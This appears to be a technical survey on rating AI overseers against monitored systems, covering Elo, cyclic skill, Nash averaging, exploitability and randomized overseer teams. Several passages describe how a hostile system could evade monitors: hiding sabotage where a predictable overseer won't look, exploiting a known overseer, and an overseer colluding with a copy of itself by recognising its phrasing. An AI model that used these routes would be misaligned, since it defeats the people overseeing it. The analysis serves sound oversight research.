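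Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). With the models' accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

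One leniency score per judge and one difficulty score per model cannot represent a judge's preference for models similar to itself. The evidence for this preference is good but not conclusive, because the analysis controlled for accuracy instead of fitting a separate score for each model. Some of the correlation between similarity and judges' scores could therefore come from an answer style that all the judges like. The models were also only answering questions and had not been told to deceive anyone.

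Similarity to the overseen model can also help an overseer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer that shares weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with the assistant it monitors. The observer outperformed existing methods on five oversight tasks, and its advantage over external overseers came partly from the shared weights. It might lose that part of its advantage when monitoring a different model, so its results on this assistant don't reliably predict how well it would monitor others.

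### Comparing an overseer with a system

Two-role scores sit on a common scale, but as with Elo ratings, only the differences between them are meaningful. Under the Rasch model, $o_i>s_j$ means only that overseer $i$ catches system $j$ more than half the time under the rules of this game, not that the overseer has greater ability. In the running example, the fitted scores put both overseers 35 Elo points above both systems, which is equivalent to the predicted catch rate of 55%.

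The rules can reverse this comparison without any change to either agent. Overseer 1 catches system 2 in only 20% of attempts, so system 2 looks stronger. But if system 2's plan requires four independent attempts to all succeed, overseer 1 catches at least one of them 59% of the time and is more likely to win. Overseer 1 catches system 1 in 90% of attempts, but if system 1 gets seven independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, overseer 1 stops all seven just 48% of the time.

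Real oversight experiments contain many such choices. In the game Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues gave each system up to five tries at writing a working backdoor. If all five failed, the system lost, whatever the overseer did. More tries would favour the systems. In their version of debate, a judge that picks a side at random wins half the time, so a judge with no skill could have an even record. Random players in their other games almost never win. It also matters how false alarms are counted, since an overseer that flags everything catches every system.

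Requiring a system to get past its overseer several times preserves the ranking of overseers against that system, because an overseer that catches it more often in one attempt also catches it more often over several. But the requirement can break additivity, so whether a Rasch model fits depends on the rules as well as the agents. Suppose one overseer catches two systems 80% and 50% of the time, and another catches them 50% and 20% of the time. These rates pass the two-by-two test. If each system must get past its overseer twice, the rates become 96% and 75% for the first overseer and 75% and 36% for the second, and they no longer pass.

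Other rule changes test different skills and may reorder the overseers themselves. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had models correct the mistakes of AI agents doing office work for an imaginary online shop. In one version, the model read a whole run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one action. In the live version, the model watched the run without knowing how it would end, and could step in once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund. The agent then carried on alone. The score is the gain in its success rate, in percentage points, over a replay with the original action:

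| | After the fact | Live |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 32.3 | 35.5 |

These are the same models on the same 62 failing runs. Sol's drop is statistically clear (p = 0.002), but Haiku's small gain could easily be due to chance, so the reversal of their order is only suggestive. Canale and Soulis found that Sol tended to step in early when watching live. In 81% of its interventions it made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The agents were making honest errors, so a live overseer facing deliberate sabotage might need still other skills.

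One comparison does remove a simple advantage in the rules. When the same models can fill both roles, let A oversee B and then let B oversee A. Under the Rasch model, the difference between the two log-odds is

$$a_{AB}-a_{BA}=(o_A+s_A)-(o_B+s_B)$$

When each pair of models plays both roles, a rule that adds the same amount to every overseer's log-odds cancels out, as home advantage does when two football teams play at both grounds. Unless the two results are combined, three models can appear to form a cycle when they do not. For example, if every model catches every other 70% of the time, A usually catches B, B usually catches C and C usually catches A, but the catches are just as frequent with the roles swapped because the game favours overseers.

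The sum $o+s$ measures overall skill at catching and evading. A model could have a high sum while being excellent at evading but only mediocre at catching, so anyone deciding whether A can safely oversee B still needs the result of the match in which A is the overseer.

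## Measures of strength that allow for cycles

People often want to describe an overseer's strength against more than one system, but a single rating can mislead them when skill is cyclic or overseers specialise. Researchers have proposed several replacements, each of which defines "stronger overseer" differently and requires different knowledge about the systems the overseer will face.

### Adding a few numbers to each rating

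Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, keeps each player's rating $r$ and adds a pair of numbers, $x$ and $y$. The predicted log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ are then

$$a_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+(x_iy_j-y_ix_j)$$

Each pair $(x,y)$ can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The extra term is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from $i$'s arrow to $j$'s, measured anticlockwise. A player therefore does better than its rating suggests against opponents whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, and worse against those on the other side. Three arrows a third of a turn apart can represent rock, paper, scissors. They also reproduce the results of the first three of Efron's dice exactly, if each arrow has length 0.79 and the dice keep their scores of 0.157, zero and −0.157. More complicated patterns need further pairs of numbers.

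Balduzzi and colleagues tested a model with one extra pair of numbers per player on eight Go programs (Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo). In the three pairings that form a cycle, the model predicted every favourite correctly, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55% against actual rates of 70%, 100% and 60%. But the model used three numbers per program, 24 in all, to fit only 28 pairings, so a close fit is not very surprising.

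One extra number for each overseer and system can be enough, with the model adding the product of the two numbers to the score difference. In the example where two overseers each catch one system 90% of the time and the other 20%, overseer 1 and system 1 could get 1.34, and overseer 2 and system 2 could get −1.34. The product is then 1.8 for same-numbered pairs and −1.8 for the others. Adding the fitted score difference of 0.4 gives log-odds of 2.2 and −1.4, which match the 90% and 20% catch rates. The extra number might reflect a leaning towards code or conversation, though someone would have to check that by looking at the cases.

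Under this model, one overseer is stronger than another only against a particular system. The model is useful to a lab that has already tested the system against several overseers and wants to predict how others will do against it. The model has no numbers for a system without results, so it can't predict anything specific about that system. Lanctot and colleagues add that duplicate players can still distort these ratings.

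### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a measure that does produce one number per player. They imagine a second game, or meta-game, played on the table of results. Two people each choose a team, which means assigning a probability to every player in the table. Each then draws one player at random from their team, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first player drawn beats the second. If the teams are $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

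$$\sum_{i,j}p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j$$

Both people choose from the same players, so neither has an advantage, and there is always at least one team that no other team beats on average. Such a team is a Nash equilibrium strategy. If there are several, the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. A player's rating is its average log-odds against this team, $p^*$:

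$$n_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

In a pure cycle of three, each player gets a third of the team and a rating of zero. Adding a copy of one player splits its third into two sixths and changes no ratings. If one player is the favourite against everyone, it is the whole team, and the others' ratings depend only on their results against it. In the table from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 beats both rivals 55% of the time, and the method correctly ranks it first, while Elo wrongly ranks player 2 above it. But the method also rates players 2 and 3 equally, because both lose to player 1 by the same margin, even though player 2 beats player 3 in 95% of their games.

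Most real tables are partly cyclic and partly transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1. They then add a transitive part of size $\varepsilon$ that favours A over B and B over C. The log-odds become $1+\varepsilon$ for A against B and for B against C, and $1-2\varepsilon$ for C against A.

| $\varepsilon$ | Team (A, B, C) | Ratings (A, B, C) |
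|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.25 | 42%, 17%, 42% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.49 | 50%, 1%, 50% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

As the transitive part grows, C keeps a large share of the team despite having the lowest score, because it is the only player that beats A. At $\varepsilon=1/2$, C and A are evenly matched. Just beyond that, A beats everyone and makes up the whole team. Between the last two rows of the table, C's chance of beating A drops from 50.5% to 49.5%, and B's rating falls from a tie for first to the equivalent of an 18% chance against the leader. Even 10,000 games between A and C would leave a standard error of half a percentage point, so luck could easily decide which of the two rows an evaluator's results match.

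The team's guarantee is much more stable than its membership. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every estimated log-odds is within some margin of the truth, a team that looks unbeatable loses by at most that margin on average. An evaluator can therefore trust the team more than the ratings. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) removes the jump by adding a penalty on uneven teams. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that small changes in the table cause only small changes in the team. The drawback is that duplicates can matter again, because splitting a share between two copies reduces a typical penalty. Ma and colleagues also compute a separate team for each context, so one set of overseers could rank highest for code and another for conversation.

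Nash averaging assumes a contest between two sides with opposed interests, which does not describe an honest system. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends the approach to any number of players with partly shared interests, and duplicates still do not affect the ratings. Rowland and colleagues study another general method, α-Rank, in which each side repeatedly switches to a choice that does better against the other's current one. Players rank higher if this process spends more time on them. With the two specialised overseers, the process never settles. When overseer 1 is on duty, system 2 replaces system 1, then overseer 2 replaces overseer 1, and so on through all four match-ups, which end up tied.

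### Were Atari agents superhuman in 2018?

Balduzzi and colleagues applied a two-role version of Nash averaging to 20 players on 54 Atari video games. The players were mostly learning agents, plus humans and an agent that pressed buttons at random. One side of the meta-game chose a mix of players, and the other chose the mix of games on which those players would score worst. Because the games have very different scoring scales, they first converted the scores in each game to a range from 0 to 1.

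Humans tied for first place with the best agents, although agents had been reported to play better than humans on this benchmark. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the agents, and that better-than-human play "has not yet been achieved".

The tie is weak evidence of equal skill. In any equilibrium, all players with a share of the team have the same rating, because a lower-rated player would have no share. The humans' inclusion in the team is more informative, because it shows that no agent outscored them on every game. Agent57's developers announced in 2020 that it had outperformed the human benchmark, so the 2018 result is little evidence about later agents.

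Lanctot and colleagues reran the analysis on eight agents and found a four-way tie that depended on only four of the 54 games. When they added humans and a random player, they found another four-way tie, which included humans. It also depended on four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On these data, an agent called Rainbow outscored each other player, including humans, on a majority of games, but it was not superhuman on the mix of games that suited it least.

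Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which agents and tasks someone chose to include. The evaluator also can't decide which tasks matter most, since the Nash equilibrium sets their weights. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" because its evaluation is always adversarial. That suits a test of oversight against a hostile system better than a test of all-round ability at video games.

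### Votes instead of scores

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order within a task matters, so the scores don't need a common scale, and the evaluator can give important tasks more votes. An agent that beats each rival on a majority of votes is called a Condorcet winner. The same method can compare overseers if each system they oversee acts as a voter and ranks them by how often they catch it.

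Overseers that never play each other can be compared by which one does better on more systems, but this can create cycles. Suppose the order of three overseers, from best to worst, is A, B, C on system 1; B, C, A on system 2; and C, A, B on system 3. Then A does better than B on two of the three systems, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two.

Voting rules differ in how they handle such a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which use the same kind of meta-game as Nash averaging, but with vote margins in place of log-odds, to produce a random mix of agents that no single agent beats on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, and adding duplicates of an agent does not change the other agents' shares. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving each agent one of four grades on every Atari game while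 still letting an opponent choose the games.

Votes ignore the size of a difference, which can be dangerous in an overseer:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer A** | 91% | 91% | 5% |
| **Overseer B** | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Overseer A wins the vote two to one, though almost anyone would rather rely on B.

A maximal lottery can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. The lottery splits almost evenly between models 1 and 3 when 49% of voters are English speakers, but puts all its probability on model 1 when 51% are. The paper proposes a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of plausible voter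 mixes. On votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, the ordinary lottery chose one model and the robust lottery spread its probability over four. In oversight, the groups of voters could be families of systems whose future proportions nobody knows.

All these methods need data, and tests are expensive. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of choosing which agents to test next and on which task, and of updating a ranking after each result. It measures the average ranking error over 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulation based on Atari results, the error for the top three agents was 0.019 with Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits ratings that disagree with as few votes as possible. The error was 0.033 with Elo and 0.241 with Nash averaging.

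This is good evidence that Elo finds an order efficiently when one exists, but the comparison assumes that one does. The artificial data came from a true ranking plus noise, and for Atari, the true ranking was taken to be the one that disagreed least with the 57 games. Nash averaging identifies the hardest tasks and was not designed to recover such a ranking, so its poor result is unsurprising.

### The best possible opponent

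A player's best response is the opponent that does best against it. The player's exploitability is the gap between what perfect play would guarantee and what the player gets against that opponent, so it does not depend on a list of opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 50 percentage points, and choosing at random has none.

A player can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their particular flaws, yet still be easy to beat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore computes exploitability exactly, using linear programming. This is possible only in fairly small games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that the calculation is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has about $10^{170}$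 decision points.

In larger games, researchers can freeze the player and train an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The best possible opponent does at least as well as the trained one, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked how close such bounds come to the true value in games where exploitability can be computed exactly. In one form of poker, their trained opponent found 99% of the exploitability of a random player, while an older hand-designed search found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the trained opponent found only 69%, while the older search found 99%. An evaluator should therefore try several kinds of attack and keep the most damaging result.

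A generally excellent opponent does not expose a player's weaknesses as well as one that targets that player. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a weak agent against a near-perfect one, which won only 30% of what a best response to the weak agent would have won. Perfect play protects against losing but isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, choosing moves at random only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

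The practical measure of an overseer is its guaranteed catch rate, the lowest rate to which any system could push it. Testing with a trained attacker gives only an upper limit on this rate. If attackers push overseer A down to 40% and overseer B down to 60%, A guarantees at most 40%, but B could still be worse if its attackers missed a weakness. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained opponents won less against later versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and describes its measure as a lower bound on exploitability for the same reason. The later versions may have been harder to exploit, or the trained opponents may have failed to find the best exploits.

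Exploitability can also give the same score to players of very different skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit. An overseer is much more useful if an attacker needs a great deal of training to beat it than if the attacker needs only a little, even if neither overseer guarantees anything against a perfect opponent.

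### Teams of overseers

Each of the two specialised overseers guarantees only 20%, because a hostile developer who knows which one is on duty can send the system it usually misses. If a lab instead picks one of them at random for each case, with equal chances, it catches either system

$$\tfrac12\times 90\%+\tfrac12\times 20\%=55\%$$

of the time. This is also the best possible guarantee with these two overseers, because a developer who picks a system at random holds any choice of overseer to 55%. Each overseer alone therefore has an exploitability of 35 points, and the random pair has none within this table. The team is stronger in the worst case than either of its members, although nobody has become better at checking anything.

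The draw has to be secret, because if the developer learns which overseer is on duty before choosing a system, the guarantee drops back to 20%. Running both overseers on every case would catch more, but it would take twice the resources.

A third overseer that catches each system 50% of the time would have the best guarantee of the three on its own. But the best team would not include it, because using it at all would lower the guarantee below 55%. A lab choosing a team should ask which weaknesses a new overseer would cover, and the overseer's individual rating is a poor guide to that.

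In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) propose measuring the strength of populations rather than individual players, because a cyclic game may have no best player. If the evaluator can choose the best mix of a population's members, adding a member never lowers the result the population can guarantee. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) argues that a varied set of strategies is harder to exploit. But variety helps only if it affects results. If a third system gets past each of the two specialised overseers 80% of the time, no mix of the two can stop it more than 20% of the time. Overseers built from similar models may well share such weaknesses.

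### What each measure needs to know about opponents

| Measure | What it needs to know about future opponents | What a "stronger" overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Multidimensional Elo** | which system, and its results against other overseers | catches that system more often |
| **Voting** | the systems and how much each should count | does better on a majority of them |
| **Robust lottery** | the groups of systems, and a range for their proportions | adds to a mix that holds up across that range |
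| **Nash averaging** | the possible systems, but not how often each appears | does better against the hardest mix of them |
| **Exploitability** | only the rules, including what a system is able to do | keeps a higher catch rate against its best response |

The measures lower in the table need less information about opponents but are more pessimistic. If a lab knows that nearly all its work will come from system 1, choosing an overseer based on the hardest mix wastes much of overseer 1's skill. Exploitability is even more pessimistic because it assumes an opponent perfectly adapted to the overseer, which may be far more capable than any system the lab will meet.

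Every measure except the last depends on a list of systems or groups, and an incomplete list can be misleading. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player that looks inferior may always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Playing more games among the listed players does not help, because the missing information is about a player not on the list.

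A list of opponents can't yet include next year's system. Exploitability covers that system in principle, but it can't be computed exactly for realistic oversight, and trained attackers give only an upper bound on how good the overseer is. A lab can still make a narrower claim that others can check, such as that attackers built from a particular model, with a stated training budget and full knowledge of the overseer, failed to push its catch rate below 80%.

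## Match records: whether cycles fade among strong players

Ratings would be much safer to use for the best overseers and the most capable systems if cycles occurred only among mediocre players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the best reason to expect this. Its spinning-top hypothesis concerns games that people play for enjoyment, such as chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft II. According to the hypothesis, if all the ways of playing such a game were stacked from weakest to strongest, with the stack wider where there are more cycles, the stack would look like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

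People keep playing a game only if practice helps them beat less experienced players, which requires some ranking by skill. They also want a variety of styles, and styles produce cycles. A chess opening may work well against certain other openings without being better overall. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. Cycles are also rare among the weakest strategies, because few strategies lose to every other.

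In chess and Go, it is certain that a perfect player cannot belong to a cycle. Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so there is a perfect way to play that never loses a pair of games with the sides swapped, while every member of a cycle loses to someone. It does not follow that cycles become rare well before perfection, which is also part of the hypothesis. And when players hide information from each other, as in poker, every predictable way of playing may lose to something. Oversight is usually more like poker, since the overseer does not know what the system is hiding and the system may not know what the overseer will check.

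### Long cycles made of signals

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain very long cycles. In their theorem, a strategy specifies a player's move in every position. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then for any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce those results. One such table is a single cycle through all of them.

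In the proof, each strategy has a number and a copy of the table. Each player encodes its number in its opening moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result for their pairing in the table and play a fixed sequence of moves that leads to it, which means the losing player loses on purpose.

In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, so every possible 47-by-47 table describes some set of strategies. In the proof for Go, the centre stays empty and each player has half of the remaining points, 180 each, to fill in any order. The choice of order can send more than 1,000 bits, after which the player due to lose resigns. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with 302 digits. In StarCraft, 60 tiny movements a second for ten minutes would send 36,000 bits.

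These strategies are very weak because they spend the opening sending a code and then often lose on purpose. An ordinary player who ignored the code and tried to win would easily beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top, since the strategies aim neither to win nor to lose in general. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not prove their hypothesis. It shows that huge cycles exist among weak strategies, but not how common cycles are among strong ones. It also guarantees equally large sets of strategies in perfect order.

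Czarnecki and colleagues calculated that the guaranteed cycle in tic-tac-toe shrinks quickly as players search further ahead. But the theorem gives only a minimum length, so longer cycles could remain.

The signalling trick is more plausible in oversight than in Go. An AI overseer might recognise a copy of itself from its phrasing and approve the copy's work. Even if the overseer was good at finding sabotage, its catch rate would then depend on which system it was checking.

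### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues needed separate measures of strength and cycles to look for the spinning-top shape in real tables of results. Their method, Nash clustering, starts with the equilibrium team used in Nash averaging, a mix of players that no other mix beats on average. Every player in that team goes into the first cluster. The method then removes those players, finds the equilibrium team among the rest, and repeats until no players are left. Earlier clusters are stronger, and larger clusters suggest more cycles at that level.

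Nash clustering puts each player in its own cluster when the players have a perfect order. It puts the first three of Efron's dice in a single cluster. In the three-player table from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats both rivals and player 2 easily beats player 3. Nash clustering gives each of these players its own cluster, in the right order, whereas the Hodge decomposition assigns a third of the table to the cyclic part.

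Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an earlier cluster never loses on average to a later one if each side can choose the best mix of its members. An individual player can still lose to someone in a later cluster. Suppose A, B and C form an even cycle, and a fourth player, D, beats A but loses by the same margin to B and C. A is then in the first cluster and D is in the second.

A large cluster also doesn't have to contain a cycle. If ten perfect tic-tac-toe players draw every game against each other, the method puts all ten in the first cluster, because it spreads the team's shares as evenly as it can. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this choice can make the upper end look wider than necessary.

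### Tests on sampled agents

Tic-tac-toe alone has about $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested samples. They used eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and miniature forms of Go, Hex and Quoridor. For each game they made 2,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the agents searched and the random seed behind some of their moves. Some agents tried to lose. Every pair played two games, each going first once. After the researchers removed agents with identical results, an average of about 1,000 per game remained.

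The ninth game was StarCraft II, and its data came from matches between 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller towards the weak and strong ends. But the strongest clusters in 3-by-3 Go still had several members.

How they made the agents may have contributed to this shape. The random seed probably matters less when an agent searches further ahead, so the strongest agents are likely to be more alike, and removing duplicates would reduce their number most. Czarnecki and colleagues raise a similar concern about AlphaStar, whose early agents seem to be trying to lose because the later ones trained to beat them. They say the result describes the agents AlphaStar's training produced, not necessarily StarCraft itself.

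A more serious problem comes from random games that Czarnecki and colleagues built themselves. In these games, each strategy has a score drawn from a bell curve. Its advantage over an opponent is the difference between their scores plus a random amount for that pairing. The random amounts, which cause the cycles, are just as large for strong strategies as for weak ones. These games still have a spinning-top shape because most strategies have middling scores, so there are more strategies at that level to form cycles.

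For example, in a group of 1,000 players whose scores follow a bell curve, we can count those within a tenth of a standard deviation of each of two levels. When three players have nearly equal scores, the random amounts largely decide who beats whom. Their three matches can turn out eight ways, two of which are cycles, so about a quarter of such trios form a cycle.

| Level | Players | Possible trios | Expected cycles |
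|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 80 | 82,160 | about 20,500 |
| **Two standard deviations above average** | 11 | 165 | about 41 |

There are about 500 times as many cycles among average players as among strong ones, yet three strong players are just as likely to form a cycle as three average ones. A lab choosing among its three best overseers needs to know how likely those three are to form a cycle, which can't be determined from the size of a cluster. A better test would take equally close trios at different skill levels and compare the share that form cycles.

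### Games that do not look like spinning tops

Not every game has this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters in Blotto keep growing as strength increases. In the version they studied, each player divides ten units among five fields and wins each field where it places more units than its opponent. The fields are interchangeable, so good play means choosing unpredictably among many divisions of the units. Kuhn poker, a poker game with a three-card deck, shows a similar pattern.

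Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists invented these games for study, whereas their hypothesis is about games that people enjoy. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting what happens in oversight, since people don't design oversight to be enjoyable. Oversight can also resemble Blotto. An overseer with time to check only a few files must choose which ones, while a hostile system chooses where to hide its sabotage. If the overseer's choice is predictable, the system can hide the sabotage in files that won't be checked, however well the overseer reads code.

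### Human chess and Xiangqi

Chess programs with limited search imitate weak human players poorly, so results from artificial agents may not carry over to people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore looked for the spinning-top shape in human games. They drew on more than a billion games from two online sites, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month.

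Most pairs of people on these sites never play each other, so Sanjaya and colleagues divided the players into rating bands and treated each band as a single player. They calculated the result for two bands by averaging the games between their members, with equal weight for each choice of colours. Both the clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, on both sites and in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players' ratings are also in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many people get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different styles.

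The consistency across years is impressive, but the method itself could produce some of this pattern. Where the sample had no games between two rating bands, the researchers used Elo's prediction, and Elo's predictions never contain a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so filling them can make play at both ends look less cyclic than it is.

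Chance can also create cycles between neighbouring bands. If two bands are 10 points apart, the higher one's expected score under Elo is 51.4%. Over 400 games, ignoring draws, the lower band would still come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. The method counts only which band came out ahead, so a lucky result can complete a cycle just as a real difference in style can.

A rating band also averages over many people's styles, so a strong cycle among three players may disappear once the researchers combine those players' results with everyone else's. The study is therefore better evidence about rating levels than about particular players, and choosing an overseer requires comparing particular players.

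Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the same method on Xiangqi (Chinese chess) in *JiangJun* and found the same shape, but they had only a little over 10,000 human games. With 50 rating bands, for example, that would be about four games for each pair of bands and choice of colours, so chance and Elo's predictions could have strongly influenced the result.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program that learned by playing itself. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The paper gives the wrong winner for the last pairing, but the results form a cycle only if the third version beat the first.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If they played only 100, the 54% result is less than one standard error above an even score, so the cycle could easily be due to luck.

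### Elite chess and StarCraft

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of rating bands. Their chess data came from more than 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. For StarCraft II, they used more than 1.7 million tournament games among about 20,000 players.

Bertrand and colleagues' model gives each player an arrow, as multidimensional Elo does, but no separate rating. If all the arrows fit within half a turn, the model puts the players in a consistent order, and if they point all the way round, it describes a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities, apart from borderline cases.

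To reduce the effect of luck, Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs of players who had met many times. In chess, the arrows formed a consistent order once every remaining pair had played more than 80 games. StarCraft looked less orderly, even with more than 200 games per pair. They conclude that both games are transitive, and chess more so. StarCraft players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing, so this difference is what one would expect if hidden information encourages cycles.

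The chess result is the best evidence here that strong human players can be put in order, but one arrow per player captures only the largest pattern in the table. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a full description has at most one orderly component, so if the first is orderly, the rest are cyclic, though perhaps too weak to change who beats whom. For StarCraft, they combined each player's games across the game's three races, which could hide cycles between the races. They tested elite chess players but no comparable group of weaker ones, so the result does not show that cycles fade as skill increases.

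### A cycle among Go programs

The cycle between AlphaGo's value version, its policy version and the program Zen is clearer, because Balduzzi and colleagues had results for each pairing of particular programs. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The predictions imply that the programs were within about 125 rating points of each other, so modest differences in style could easily produce a cycle.

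The spinning-top hypothesis can accommodate this cycle because the full AlphaGo, which combined both kinds of network, was stronger than these two versions. But the cycle shows that the problem extends beyond beginners and strategies that lose on purpose. It also affected predictions for the whole group of eight Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the overall error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. Multidimensional Elo reduced this error from 0.85 to 0.35.

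### What match records leave out

Even very large collections of games contain few direct tests of transitivity. The chess data that Tang and colleagues used covers about 185,000 players and 11.6 million games. These players could form 17 billion pairs, so fewer than one pair in 1,400 can have met. Testing a trio for a cycle requires all three pairs to have met, preferably many times. Tang and colleagues therefore consider transitivity itself hard to test on most real records, though they could reject Elo's stronger assumptions.

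They also found that players' skill changes over time, which can create false cycles. Suppose A beats B one year, B beats C the next, and C then practises and beats A. Together the three results look like a cycle, even though the players may have had a consistent order at every moment.

Matchmaking also leaves gaps in the records. Bertrand and colleagues note that Lichess has few games between high-rated and low-rated players, so a weak player who knew how to beat a particular champion would rarely face that champion. When organisers use ratings to choose opponents, ratings affect pairings, which then affect later ratings. Hamilton and colleagues argue that this feedback helps explain why such ratings may never settle.

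The records also contain only the strategies people chose to play. Most players want to win against whomever they meet, so they have little reason to keep a strategy that beats one opponent and loses to everyone else. An evaluator looking for a player's weaknesses needs that kind of strategy, and it could exist even if the highest-rated players fall into an orderly ranking.

People sometimes prepare for a particular opponent, but a fixed program is much easier to prepare for. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, and researchers later trained opponents to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An oversight log could have the same gap as a collection of ordinary chess games. It would record how an overseer did against the systems developers happened to run, and perhaps none of those had trained to get past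 that overseer.

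## Training experiments: self-play and opponents trained to exploit

Few players in match records specialise in beating one opponent, but researchers can train such specialists and use them to test the strongest game programs. Those programs learned mostly by playing against themselves, a method with a known weakness when skill is cyclic.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until it beats that copy. The adjusted program then becomes the next opponent. IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and DeepMind later used it for chess and Go.

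If skill is transitive, beating the current version guarantees progress. Version 3 beats version 2, which beats version 1, so version 3 also beats version 1, and the program can never return to an earlier version. It will eventually reach the best strategy if the number of possible strategies is finite and the algorithm always finds an improvement when one exists.

When ratings predict results exactly, training against any fixed opponent would in principle work as well as self-play, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, because whatever raises a player's rating helps it against everyone. But an evenly matched opponent, which self-play always supplies, is much more useful in practice. Under the Elo formula, a gain of 10 rating points raises the win rate by 1.4 percentage points against an equal, but by less than 0.06 percentage points against an opponent 800 points weaker, a change that a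 learner could hardly detect.

In rock, paper, scissors, self-play cycles without producing a stronger player. A program that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, which is the only measure of improvement that self-play uses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes such an agent as "chasing its tail".

The same thing can happen gradually. In Balduzzi and colleagues' disc game, players have arrows like those in multidimensional Elo but no ratings, so each beats any player whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The quickest way to beat the current version is to turn clockwise. If each update turns the arrow by 10 degrees, every version beats the one before it by the same margin. The version after 17 updates still beats the original, but the version after 19 loses to it. A developer who tested each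 version only against the previous one would miss this reversal.

### Training against past versions

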